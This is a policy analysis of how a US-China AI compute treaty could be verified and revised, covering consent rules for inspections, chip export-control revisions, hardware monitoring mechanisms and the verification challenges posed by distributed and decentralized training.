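Before a government signs an arms control agreement, it compares what inspectors will see on its territory with what it will learn about its rival. If a secretariat or other states can add to the inspectors' powers later, the government cannot make that comparison. Supporters of consent therefore argue that a change should bind only the states that accept it, at least when it lets inspectors see something new. The secretariat's staff could still replace a broken camera without seeking consent.

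Suppose China joins the US-China agreement when inspectors only count chips and read power meters, but the treaty lets a council majority add techniques. Two years later the council votes to re-run recorded work, and China has to hand over snapshots of models that it never agreed to show anyone. China might then leave the agreement, or might never sign it if it foresaw this. States made similar complaints when the IAEA began planning inspections for each country as a whole, and after contested votes at the chemical weapons inspectorate. Letting a secretariat revise its methods quickly achieves little if the countries it most needs to inspect stay outside the agreement.

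### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Governments often refuse inspections even when both sides would gain from limiting their weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this by a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must be likely enough to detect cheating without revealing so much that the other side gains too large a military advantage. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it.

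Their model expresses the first requirement as a formula. A state can try to arm in secret, at a cost of *k* in each period. The attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and the new weapons then become known. If it fails, monitoring exposes it with probability *τ*. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapons than if the other side caught and punished it. Without the model's discount for time, a deal can hold if:

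(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

The left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit. With invented values of *λ* = 0.1, *S* = 10, *G* = 60 and *k* = 1, monitoring needs at least a 44 per cent chance of exposing a failed attempt to deter cheating. If the method decays and that chance falls to 20 per cent, the left side falls to 2.8 while the right side stays at 5, so cheating becomes worthwhile.

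Inspectors would then need a better method, but it might break the second requirement. In the model, opening up to inspectors can improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict and worsen the host's. If the shift is large enough, a revision that makes cheating unprofitable for the host can leave the monitoring state better off abandoning the deal and using what it has learned. The model assumes that both sides know all these values. In practice, the host usually knows best which secrets a new method would expose, which is a good reason to ask for its consent.

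The historical record fits the trade-off. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. These cases concern what states would accept when they negotiated a deal, so applying them to rules for changing methods afterwards is an inference, though a natural one.

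### A data centre with two kinds of customer

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares 24 military technologies by their *distinguishability*, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and their *integration*, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use them. When a technology is widely used, inspectors have more chances to see things unrelated to the agreement.

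| Technology | Main difficulty | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Few difficulties | Long-range ballistic missiles |
| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Detecting violations, but states can accept intrusive inspections | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Protecting other secrets, so inspectors get limited access | Aircraft, naval vessels |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | Both at once | Drones, cyber weapons, space systems |

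Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row a "dead zone" because states failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in it. They do not claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

A data centre might have 10,000 H100s, of which 8,000 answer requests from companies and 2,000 analyse intelligence for the armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by a technology's physical features, how states develop it, how they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. Here both kinds of customer can use the same chips in the same building, with similar software, and the operator can switch a chip from one to the other between jobs. Integration is also high, because the site serves both businesses and the armed forces. The data centre therefore seems to belong in the dead zone.

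The imagined agreement makes the task somewhat easier because it limits large training runs whoever the customer is. Inspectors would have to tell a forbidden run from other work but would not need to know which work was military. Still, each method would reveal something more. A chip count would show the other government how large the site is. Continuous power readings might also show when the military customer was busy, perhaps before an operation. If inspectors re-ran randomly chosen entries from the records, about one in five of those entries could be intelligence work.

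A host that accepts the chip count has therefore not accepted the other two techniques, even if a secretariat regards all three as routine. The host could move its military work to a separate building, which would make the commercial site easier to open to inspectors. But the military building could hold a secret training run, so the two governments would still need to agree on how to check it.

### Three inspections or seven

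In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors were needed, but their visits also created opportunities for spying. In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Mark Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not figures from technical experts. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

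An AI inspectorate would face similar choices. In the earlier example, re-running 30 entries instead of ten raised the chance of finding a secret training run from 65 to 96 per cent, but it also required the host to show three times as much of its work. The staff can calculate the gain in detection, but no calculation can determine whether it is worth the extra disclosure to both governments. This weakens the argument that a director general should set such numbers because they are technical.

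Daley applies the lesson to an agreement much like the weaker version imagined here, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring of them. He mainly argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Better AI analysis would help inspectors find a forbidden run, but it would also let them infer more from innocuous data. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and, combined with satellite pictures and hiring records, might reveal when its next model was due. Inspectors could also store the data and analyse them years later with stronger AI. A host would have to consider all this before agreeing, and opponents at home could use any remaining uncertainty to demand still more monitoring.

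On this argument, better monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach, and could also make an existing agreement more intrusive without any formal change. If inspectors kept the same power meters but used a much better model to interpret the readings, they would learn more from data the host had already agreed to supply. A rule requiring consent to new instruments would not cover this, so the treaty would also have to limit what inspectors may do with the data.

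Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the host check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. If it did, a state could agree once to a filter and then let the staff replace the sensors behind it. His argument supports a state's right to decide how much uncertainty to accept and which data leave its sites, but it gives much less support to a veto over each new sensor.

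Consent cannot create an interest in restraint, and Daley does not claim that it can. He assumes that both countries want early warning and that neither expects a small lead to become permanent. If a lead in AI brought lasting dominance, *G* in the formula above would be very large. Doubling *G* to 120 would raise the right side to 11, while the left side can never exceed 10, so the deal would fail even if detection were certain.

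### Deals between leaders

If each new obligation needs consent, the form of the agreement matters a good deal. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators for a post called *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris told the podcast host Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect Trump to negotiate directly with Xi after a deadly AI incident, and Jeremie's example is a month-long power cut that kills two million people. He thinks the United States could not yet verify that China had kept such a deal. His view of treaties seems to have hardened quickly, since NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* quotes him in July 2026 as thinking that a treaty would "have to be on the table".

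Others object to binding limits in any form. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) state their view in the title *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talks but warns that other countries could catch up if the United States agreed to limit its companies. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would have experts exchange technical practices without negotiating anything. These proposals would avoid the problem of revision by creating no obligations, but they would also leave inspectors nothing to verify.

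A deal between leaders could set real limits, and it might suit a technology that changes quickly. The two presidents could agree on a ceiling and a set of verification methods for one year at a time. If a method lasted three years, they would have at least two chances to replace it before it failed. Both states would consent at each renewal, without needing a Senate vote or a director general's emergency power. The leaders could agree on a change and make it legally usable on the same day.

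The date when inspectors start using the new method would hardly change. A chipmaker would have little reason to spend years designing a meter for an agreement that might lapse in months, and experienced inspectors might not take a job that could end so soon. The United States might also need legislation before foreign inspectors could enter private data centres, which would involve Congress again.

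Frequent renewal would create another risk, because each expiry date would let either government demand something in return for renewing. The United States and China already have a short-term trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If an AI deal expired in the same month, either side might withhold renewal to win a concession on tariffs. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) argues for this reason that safety talks should be kept separate from the economic contest.

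Leaders also change. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI talks with China, but he told the Los Angeles Times that the team did not seem particularly interested (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The talks stopped for about two years. If inspections had depended on the talks, they might have stopped too.

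Short deals would therefore help most with changes that need no new equipment, such as lowering a threshold or re-running more entries. For new hardware they could make matters worse, unless the two governments also made a longer commitment to the inspectors and the factories. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies another need, for agencies on both sides that can define risk thresholds and evaluate models. Leaders cannot meet that need just by signing a deal. The paper describes the American system as voluntary and incomplete, and finds that China has no agency clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier AI.

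### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Official talks are still far from any of these designs. People who attended the first round, in Geneva in 2024, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Seth Center, who led the American delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and China's leaders discuss them more openly. He also thinks Beijing may see an advantage in letting American companies slow down alone.

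In September 2026 the US and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. They reached an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes it. They are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

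The public statements closest to the issue of inspection are general ones about outside control. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he later claimed that China also wanted to leave AI as it is (Prescott, 2026, *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*). Xi has called for AI to remain under human control, but in July he also opposed "placing one country's security over that of others" (The Korea Times). A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology.

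The current dispute over chips is about who may buy or rent them. The US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips on 16 November, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This dispute would make a shared chip inventory harder to negotiate. One estimate, in Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, puts China's computing power at a seventh of America's. Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that Chinese chipmaking is "probably many years behind". Even an inventory, the simplest verification method, would replace such estimates with facts and show Washington how well its export controls were working, which Beijing has reason to hide.

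Both governments' statements suggest that they would want a veto over new obligations. The statements are weaker evidence that a veto would bring either country into an agreement, since Trump objects to international control of AI in general. Positions could also change quickly after an accident. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in the Hindustan Times article that agreement on concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis".

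### When the objecting state is cheating

A veto protects states that cheat as well as states with legitimate secrets. The government in the earlier example, which had learned to train models over slow cables, could justify its veto by claiming to protect military data.

A state that refuses intrusive inspections is sometimes protecting its security rather than hiding a violation. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Treating every refusal as proof of cheating would have led to the wrong conclusion. But refusing did not protect Iraq. The inspections never reassured other governments, and Coe and Vaynman think this contributed to the war of 2003.

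Even under majority rule, China could turn inspectors away if a council approved a new technique over its objection, and a treaty body has no police to stop it. The vote would make the refusal a breach, which would give other states a clearer reason to respond. Under a consent rule, the refusal would be lawful, and the United States would have to decide whether its suspicions justified ending the agreement. It might hesitate, because ending the agreement would mean giving up the inspections it still had.

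Consent would also apply only to new obligations. A state that had already agreed to let inspectors re-run its records could not stop them from re-running more entries, unless the treaty fixed the number. To block detection completely, a cheating state would have to defeat every method it had accepted at the start. This gives supporters of consent a reason to negotiate broad access in the original treaty, even though that makes states more reluctant to sign.

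These replies are weakest when a violation is quick. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 1,000 hidden H100s a month, and two governments could spend longer than that arguing over whether a refusal was honest. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the same chips would take nearly ten months, long enough for an objection, a negotiation and perhaps a compromise. A consent rule is therefore much safer if the treaty sets the higher ceiling, or if inspectors can search for small clusters from the start of the treaty.

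## How quickly new chips outdate verification methods

How often an AI agreement's verification methods would need revision depends partly on how quickly chips improve. A new generation of chips could cause three problems. The treaty's definition of an AI chip might no longer cover the right products. Measurements that inspectors calibrated on old chips might be inaccurate on new ones. And if the agreement relied on an on-chip mechanism, engineers would have to build it into each new design. The United States has revised its own definition of a restricted chip several times since 2022, which provides a record of the first problem, but the evidence on the other two is mostly estimates.

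### How often new chips arrive

An inspectorate should expect a new or upgraded AI chip from each of Nvidia, Google and Huawei about once a year. Nvidia introduced the H100 in March 2022, the Blackwell generation in March 2024 and the Rubin generation in January 2026. It also announced upgrades in between, the H200 in November 2023 and Blackwell Ultra in March 2025, and it plans Rubin Ultra for 2027 and a generation called Feynman for 2028. Google announced four versions of its AI chip, the TPU, between August 2023 and April 2025. Huawei published a schedule in September 2025 with new Ascend chips in 2026, 2027 and 2028. Companies usually announce chips months before they deliver them, so an inspectorate would get some warning.

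If a treaty covers every chip above some minimum performance, it also covers faster chips released later, so they do not automatically outdate its definition. Problems are more likely to come from chips that companies design to stay just below the minimum, and from ordinary products that eventually rise above it.

### What happens to a limit of 16 H100s

The September draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies states its limit for undeclared clusters, 16 H100s, in *total processing performance* (TPP), a unit American export rules also use. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,840 and the cluster limit is 253,440. A chip that performed twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers would have the same TPP, so a designer could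 not escape the limit just by using shorter numbers.

As chips improve, fewer of them fit under the limit.

| Chip | TPP | Chips allowed in an undeclared cluster |
|---|---|---|
| A chip at the 2022 US export limit | 4,800 | 52 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,840 | 16 |
| A chip at the limit in a January 2026 US rule | 21,000 | 12 |
| Nvidia B200 (2024), from Nvidia's published speed | 36,000 | 7 |

An owner could keep two standard eight-chip H100 servers without declaring them, but would have to declare a single eight-chip B200 server. If the best chips doubled in capacity every two years from 2022, one chip would reach the declaration limit in 2030.

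A limit of "16 chips" would have aged much worse. At the speeds used earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen of the imagined 2030 chips would need less than four months, and their owner would still not have to declare them. A limit on computing capacity would keep that time at five years, whatever chips the owner bought. It would also be fairer between countries whose chips differ in speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 combines 384 Ascend chips and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 combines 72 Nvidia chips, but by published figures the Huawei system is less than twice as fast at 16-bit work. China would have little reason to accept a limit that counted chips and so treated the Huawei system as more than five times as large.

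The disadvantage is that inspectors would have more and more to inspect. A university with one good server might have to move it to a declared site, and governments would probably ask to raise the limit. But algorithmic progress could let smaller clusters train dangerous models, which would be a reason to lower it.

TPP could also become ambiguous. Suppose a future chip did 2,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 12,000 trillion 4-bit ones. Its TPP would be 32,000 by the first figure and 48,000 by the second, so the limit would allow either seven of these chips or five. The draft does not specify which figure to use. TPP also leaves out memory, which MIRI added to its own version two months later. So stating a limit in capacity makes revisions rarer, but someone would still have to update how capacity is measured.

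### Four years of American revisions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips companies need a licence to export. It wants to keep advanced chips away from China, while treaty inspectors would mainly want to know where they are. But both face the difficulty of writing a definition of these chips that designers cannot easily avoid.

The first rule, in October 2022, restricted chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second, according to TechSpot. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which were legal to sell under the rule. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says BIS thought such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

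A year later BIS removed the limit on data exchange, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip designed for data centres. Buyers could have avoided that limit by combining many smaller chips, so BIS added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) gives the threshold as 5.92, just below the 6.04 of Nvidia's older A100. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres would be under the TPP limit but over the density limit, with a density of 6.7. BIS also required companies to notify it before exporting certain chips that fell just below the limits. The new definition affected at least one product outside data centres, Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card.

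BIS has continued to revise the rules about once a year.

| Rule published | Main change | What it responded to | Months since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts powerful chips with fast connections | China's use of AI for weapons and surveillance | – |
| October 2023 | Drops connection speed, adds performance density | Chips designed to fit the old limits | 12 |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory | Possible workarounds | 14 |
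| January 2025 | Makes chip factories check their customers more closely | Requests for clearer procedures | 1 |
| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case review of sales of the H200 and weaker chips to China | A decision by President Trump | 12 |
| November 2026 | Restricts data centres that rent large capacity to Chinese companies | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | 10 |

BIS did all this without seeking any other government's consent, and it usually put rules into effect before considering public comments. It issued the 2022 rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect while the public can still comment. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) answers 43 comments on 78 topics and defends the practice, arguing that waiting six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components. An interim final rule resembles the emergency power in the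 September draft, except that it does not lapse after 30 days without approval.

The fastest change loosened the rules. According to JD Supra, Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. BIS published the rule on 15 January, a little over five weeks later. The *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) sets the limits at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second. It took effect immediately, with no prior comment period. Such speed might worry a treaty partner more than it reassures them, because a government that can tighten a definition in five weeks can probably relax it just as quickly.

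Closing the gap for rented chips took much longer. The October 2023 rule restricted exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, it did not expressly cover Chinese companies that rented time on chips in Malaysia, for example. BIS closed the gap 37 months later, in November 2026. The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. By the earlier arithmetic, that could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 38 days. Like the treaty drafts' cluster limit, the threshold applies to total capacity, and it counts linked data centres together, so according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), operators cannot avoid it by splitting the capacity between sites.

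The delay seems to have had legal and political causes. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill that would give it wider powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. The Treasury and Commerce departments also disagreed. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have held back restrictions on one company to avoid a "blow up" with China. A treaty body could face a similar delay if a new way of using chips fell outside its original powers, and it would have to persuade two governments.

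Foreign governments could not veto American rules, but their objections still mattered, and BIS's speed in writing a new rule did not ensure its enforcement. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Industry and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it 18 months later and confirms that nobody ever enforced it.

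A treaty might need fewer revisions if it borrowed an idea from the January 2025 American rule on chip factories. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise, for instance because an approved company designed them. A treaty could likewise treat any advanced chip as an AI chip until its maker proved that it was not. A company with an unusual design would then have to go to the inspectors before selling it, instead of leaving them to discover it afterwards. The burden would fall on makers of harmless chips, who might wait months for an exemption.

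### Readings from an unfamiliar chip

Even with an up-to-date definition, inspectors could underestimate the computing capacity of new chips. Suppose they estimate a site's capacity from its power use, and its chips draw 7 megawatts. Nvidia rates an H100 at up to 700 watts, so that power could supply 10,000 H100s. A B200 draws about 1,000 watts but is 2.3 times as fast, so the same power could supply 7,000 B200s, with the capacity of 15,900 H100s. Inspectors who still used the H100 figure would miss the equivalent of 5,900 H100s, enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP run in five days.

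Inspectors could avoid this mistake by looking at the chips and applying the right conversion. Telling training from other work would be harder, because a new chip might have a different power pattern for each. One open research problem that Baker and colleagues list is predicting the highest efficiency an operator could reach, and the power it would use, for a given job and set of chips. Inspectors would need to repeat such a prediction for each important new chip, and perhaps after major software updates.

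To calibrate their instruments, inspectors would need samples of the chip, preferably before its maker sold it in large numbers. The January 2026 export rule offers a partial model. Before an exporter can ship H200s to China, an independent laboratory must test a sample from each shipment and confirm specifications such as TPP and memory speed. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the tests there. China would hardly accept that in a treaty, so the two countries would need a joint laboratory or one in each country. Laboratory staff could then recalibrate the instruments for each new chip without changing the treaty. If there were no such laboratory, a company might refuse to hand over an unreleased chip, and the first inspections of that chip would rely on guesses.

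### Hardware that takes years to replace

On-chip mechanisms would take far longer to revise. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that securely count their own operations. A company that released one new chip a year might release one to four before the first version of the secure chips was ready.

Baker and colleagues propose openly published security designs that leading chipmakers could adopt, and a company could reuse a proven design from one chip generation to the next. But inspectors would still have to confirm that each new chip contained the agreed circuit and no hidden way around it. One method would be to scan the finished chip and compare its layout with the design files, which Baker and colleagues also list as an unsolved problem.

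Old chips would remain in use long after a better mechanism was available. Since 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, has spread the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts, which roughly indicates how long it expects to use them. Suppose the two governments agreed on a new mechanism at the start of 2027, engineers took three years to get it into production, and every chip lasted six years. The first chips with the mechanism would appear in 2030, and the last ones without it would retire at the end of 2035, nine years after the agreement.

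Even if the world's computing capacity doubled every year, millions of older chips without the mechanism would still exist after three years. They would make up at most an eighth of the total, but a violator needs only about 1,000 H100s for a month. It would be better to gather the older chips in a few closely watched sites, where inspectors could count them and check their work by other means. Owners would then have to move them, and those who used them for secret work might refuse.

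Adding equipment to existing chips would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one such device, a secure processor beside the AI chip, in less than two years and then fit it to chips already in use. The device could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip connects to. The estimate covers only design and testing. If one device could monitor a server with eight chips, the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would need about 2.5 million devices, which factories would have to build and both governments would have to trust. Baker and colleagues say the strongest network monitors would also require new hardware around the chips, so not every version could go into an existing server.

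### Which changes are parameters and which are techniques

Officials can draft a change of parameter in days, whether it is a new limit on total processing performance (TPP), a different definition of an AI chip or a smaller cluster size. The United States, acting alone, took between five weeks and 14 months to make such changes, and spent much of that time deciding what it wanted. A secretariat with emergency powers could shorten this step, but owners would still need time to declare clusters that the new limit covered.

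Recalibrating a power meter is a small change of technique that staff could make themselves if states had promised them sample chips. Attached monitors and on-chip mechanisms are also techniques, but a faster vote on them would save only weeks or months from a process that takes several years. The American limit on rented computing is harder to classify. The 12 million TPP figure is a parameter, but the rule also makes data centres disclose who their customers are, which in a treaty would be a new access right.

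How quickly on-chip mechanisms can be revised depends more on chipmakers' schedules than on the treaty's voting rules. Nvidia named its 2028 generation in March 2025. If a council discovered a flaw in 2027, it might already be too late to change the 2028 chip, and the fix would have to wait for the next generation.

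## What distributed and decentralized training changes for verification

A new way of training can weaken a verification method even if nobody builds a new chip. Inspectors who search for large sites, or who exempt small ones, assume that the chips in a large training run must be close together. Researchers have been reducing the need for this for several years. *Distributed training* means training one model across several data centres. *Decentralized training* is distributed training over ordinary internet links, on machines with many owners. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on the consequences for governance, makes a similar distinction between large companies that link their own data centres and communities that train models online.

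### Why chips need fast links

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips split a batch of data, and each calculates corrections to the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The chips then combine their corrections so they all start the next step with the same model. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips may exchange updates several times a second.

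Large models don't fit on one chip, so chips also have to pass each other intermediate results during a training step. In November 2026 Nvidia reported training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 of its GB300 chips, according to *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026). The cluster performed 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, enough to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 21 hours. It reached that speed partly because Nvidia had found a way for the chips to exchange data while still calculating.

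The same procedure would be far too slow over a home internet connection. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange of 32-bit corrections would take about eight days. The run would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years.

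### How sites can exchange less often

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known solution, DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for up to 500 steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved and shares only that total change.
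4. The system averages the changes and applies the result to the shared model, and every site starts again from there.

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.80, the average change is −0.15, and both sites continue from 0.85. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous update, a technique called momentum, which produced much better models than plain averaging.

To see how much this saves, suppose several sites train a model with 100 billion parameters and each step takes ten seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, one full set of changes is 1.6 trillion bits, or 200 gigabytes.

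| Interval between exchanges | Bits per parameter | Average speed at which each site must send |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (10 seconds) | 16 | 160 gigabits a second |
| 500 steps (83 minutes) | 16 | 320 megabits a second |
| 500 steps (83 minutes) | 4 | 80 megabits a second |

The last figure is only a little above Epoch AI's typical home upload speed. It applies only if sites can send data while they compute, which a later version of DiLoCo allows by exchanging the model in pieces. Developers can also send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange.

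When sites train separately for longer, their copies of the model drift further apart, which makes the final model worse. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight harms the model as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one site to produce an equally good model.

### One company across its own sites

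Large companies already train across several buildings. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings, and that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. In both cases, the sites exchanged corrections at every step, so they didn't need DiLoCo.

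Epoch AI also examined whether a company could do this on a far larger scale. In its design, 23 American sites share a 10-gigawatt run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the computation it estimates for xAI's Grok 4. The sites would exchange corrections every five seconds over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus, which is simpler to build and more reliable, until they run short of power.

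Google has also shown that a company could do without the special fibre, at least for smaller models. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for the ordinary method. The resulting models were almost as accurate, averaging 64.1 per cent on tests against 64.4 per cent.

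The largest models in the comparison of sizes in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) had 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier models. However, the paper finds that Decoupled DiLoCo compares better with ordinary training as models grow.

### Training over the internet

The runs below used internet links. The computation figures for the Consilience, Covenant and Orion runs follow the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per training token (a fragment of a word). MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

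| Run | Parameters | Computation (FLOP) | Hardware | Reported efficiency | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 participants with 8 H100s each | Chips calculating 82% of the time | 33% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 3 × 10²³ | – | – | 24% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | Up to 20 participants, typically with 8 B200s each | Chips calculating 94.5% of the time | 67% |
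| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 single A100s in five data centres | About 65% of data-centre speed | – |
| Pluralis open run | 7.5 billion | – | About 1,700 consumer-grade chips | – | – |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes the most important of these runs. Participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates. Anyone with suitable chips could join without the organisers' approval, and an automatic check rejected bad or copied work. The resulting model scored slightly higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says users would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

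Orion-100B is larger than Covenant-72B but is weaker evidence. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that his company stopped the run after two days, when the model had seen about a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. The company rented all the chips itself, so the run was distributed but not really decentralized. The claim that it was the largest run over the open internet is also disputable, since 0G, a competitor, advertises a system for 107 billion parameters.

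All these runs are far smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI's figures imply that Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they had been, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would be about 5,000 times the size of Covenant-72B. The hardware gap is similar. Covenant-72B used about 135 B200s at a time on average, while xAI's Colossus 2 site has 550,000 chips of the same generation, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*.

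For inspectors, though, how close a training run comes to the treaty's compute limit matters more than how far it is behind the frontier. Covenant-72B used almost half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI's proposed treaty would allow anyone, and 48 times the threshold above which it would require approval and monitoring.

### What still holds decentralized training back

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most low-communication methods need the whole model at every site. The smallest participant's memory therefore limits the size of the model. Orion-100B and the Pluralis run avoided this by giving each participant only part of the model. But participants then have to pass data to each other at every step, and Orion-100B lost about a third of its speed.

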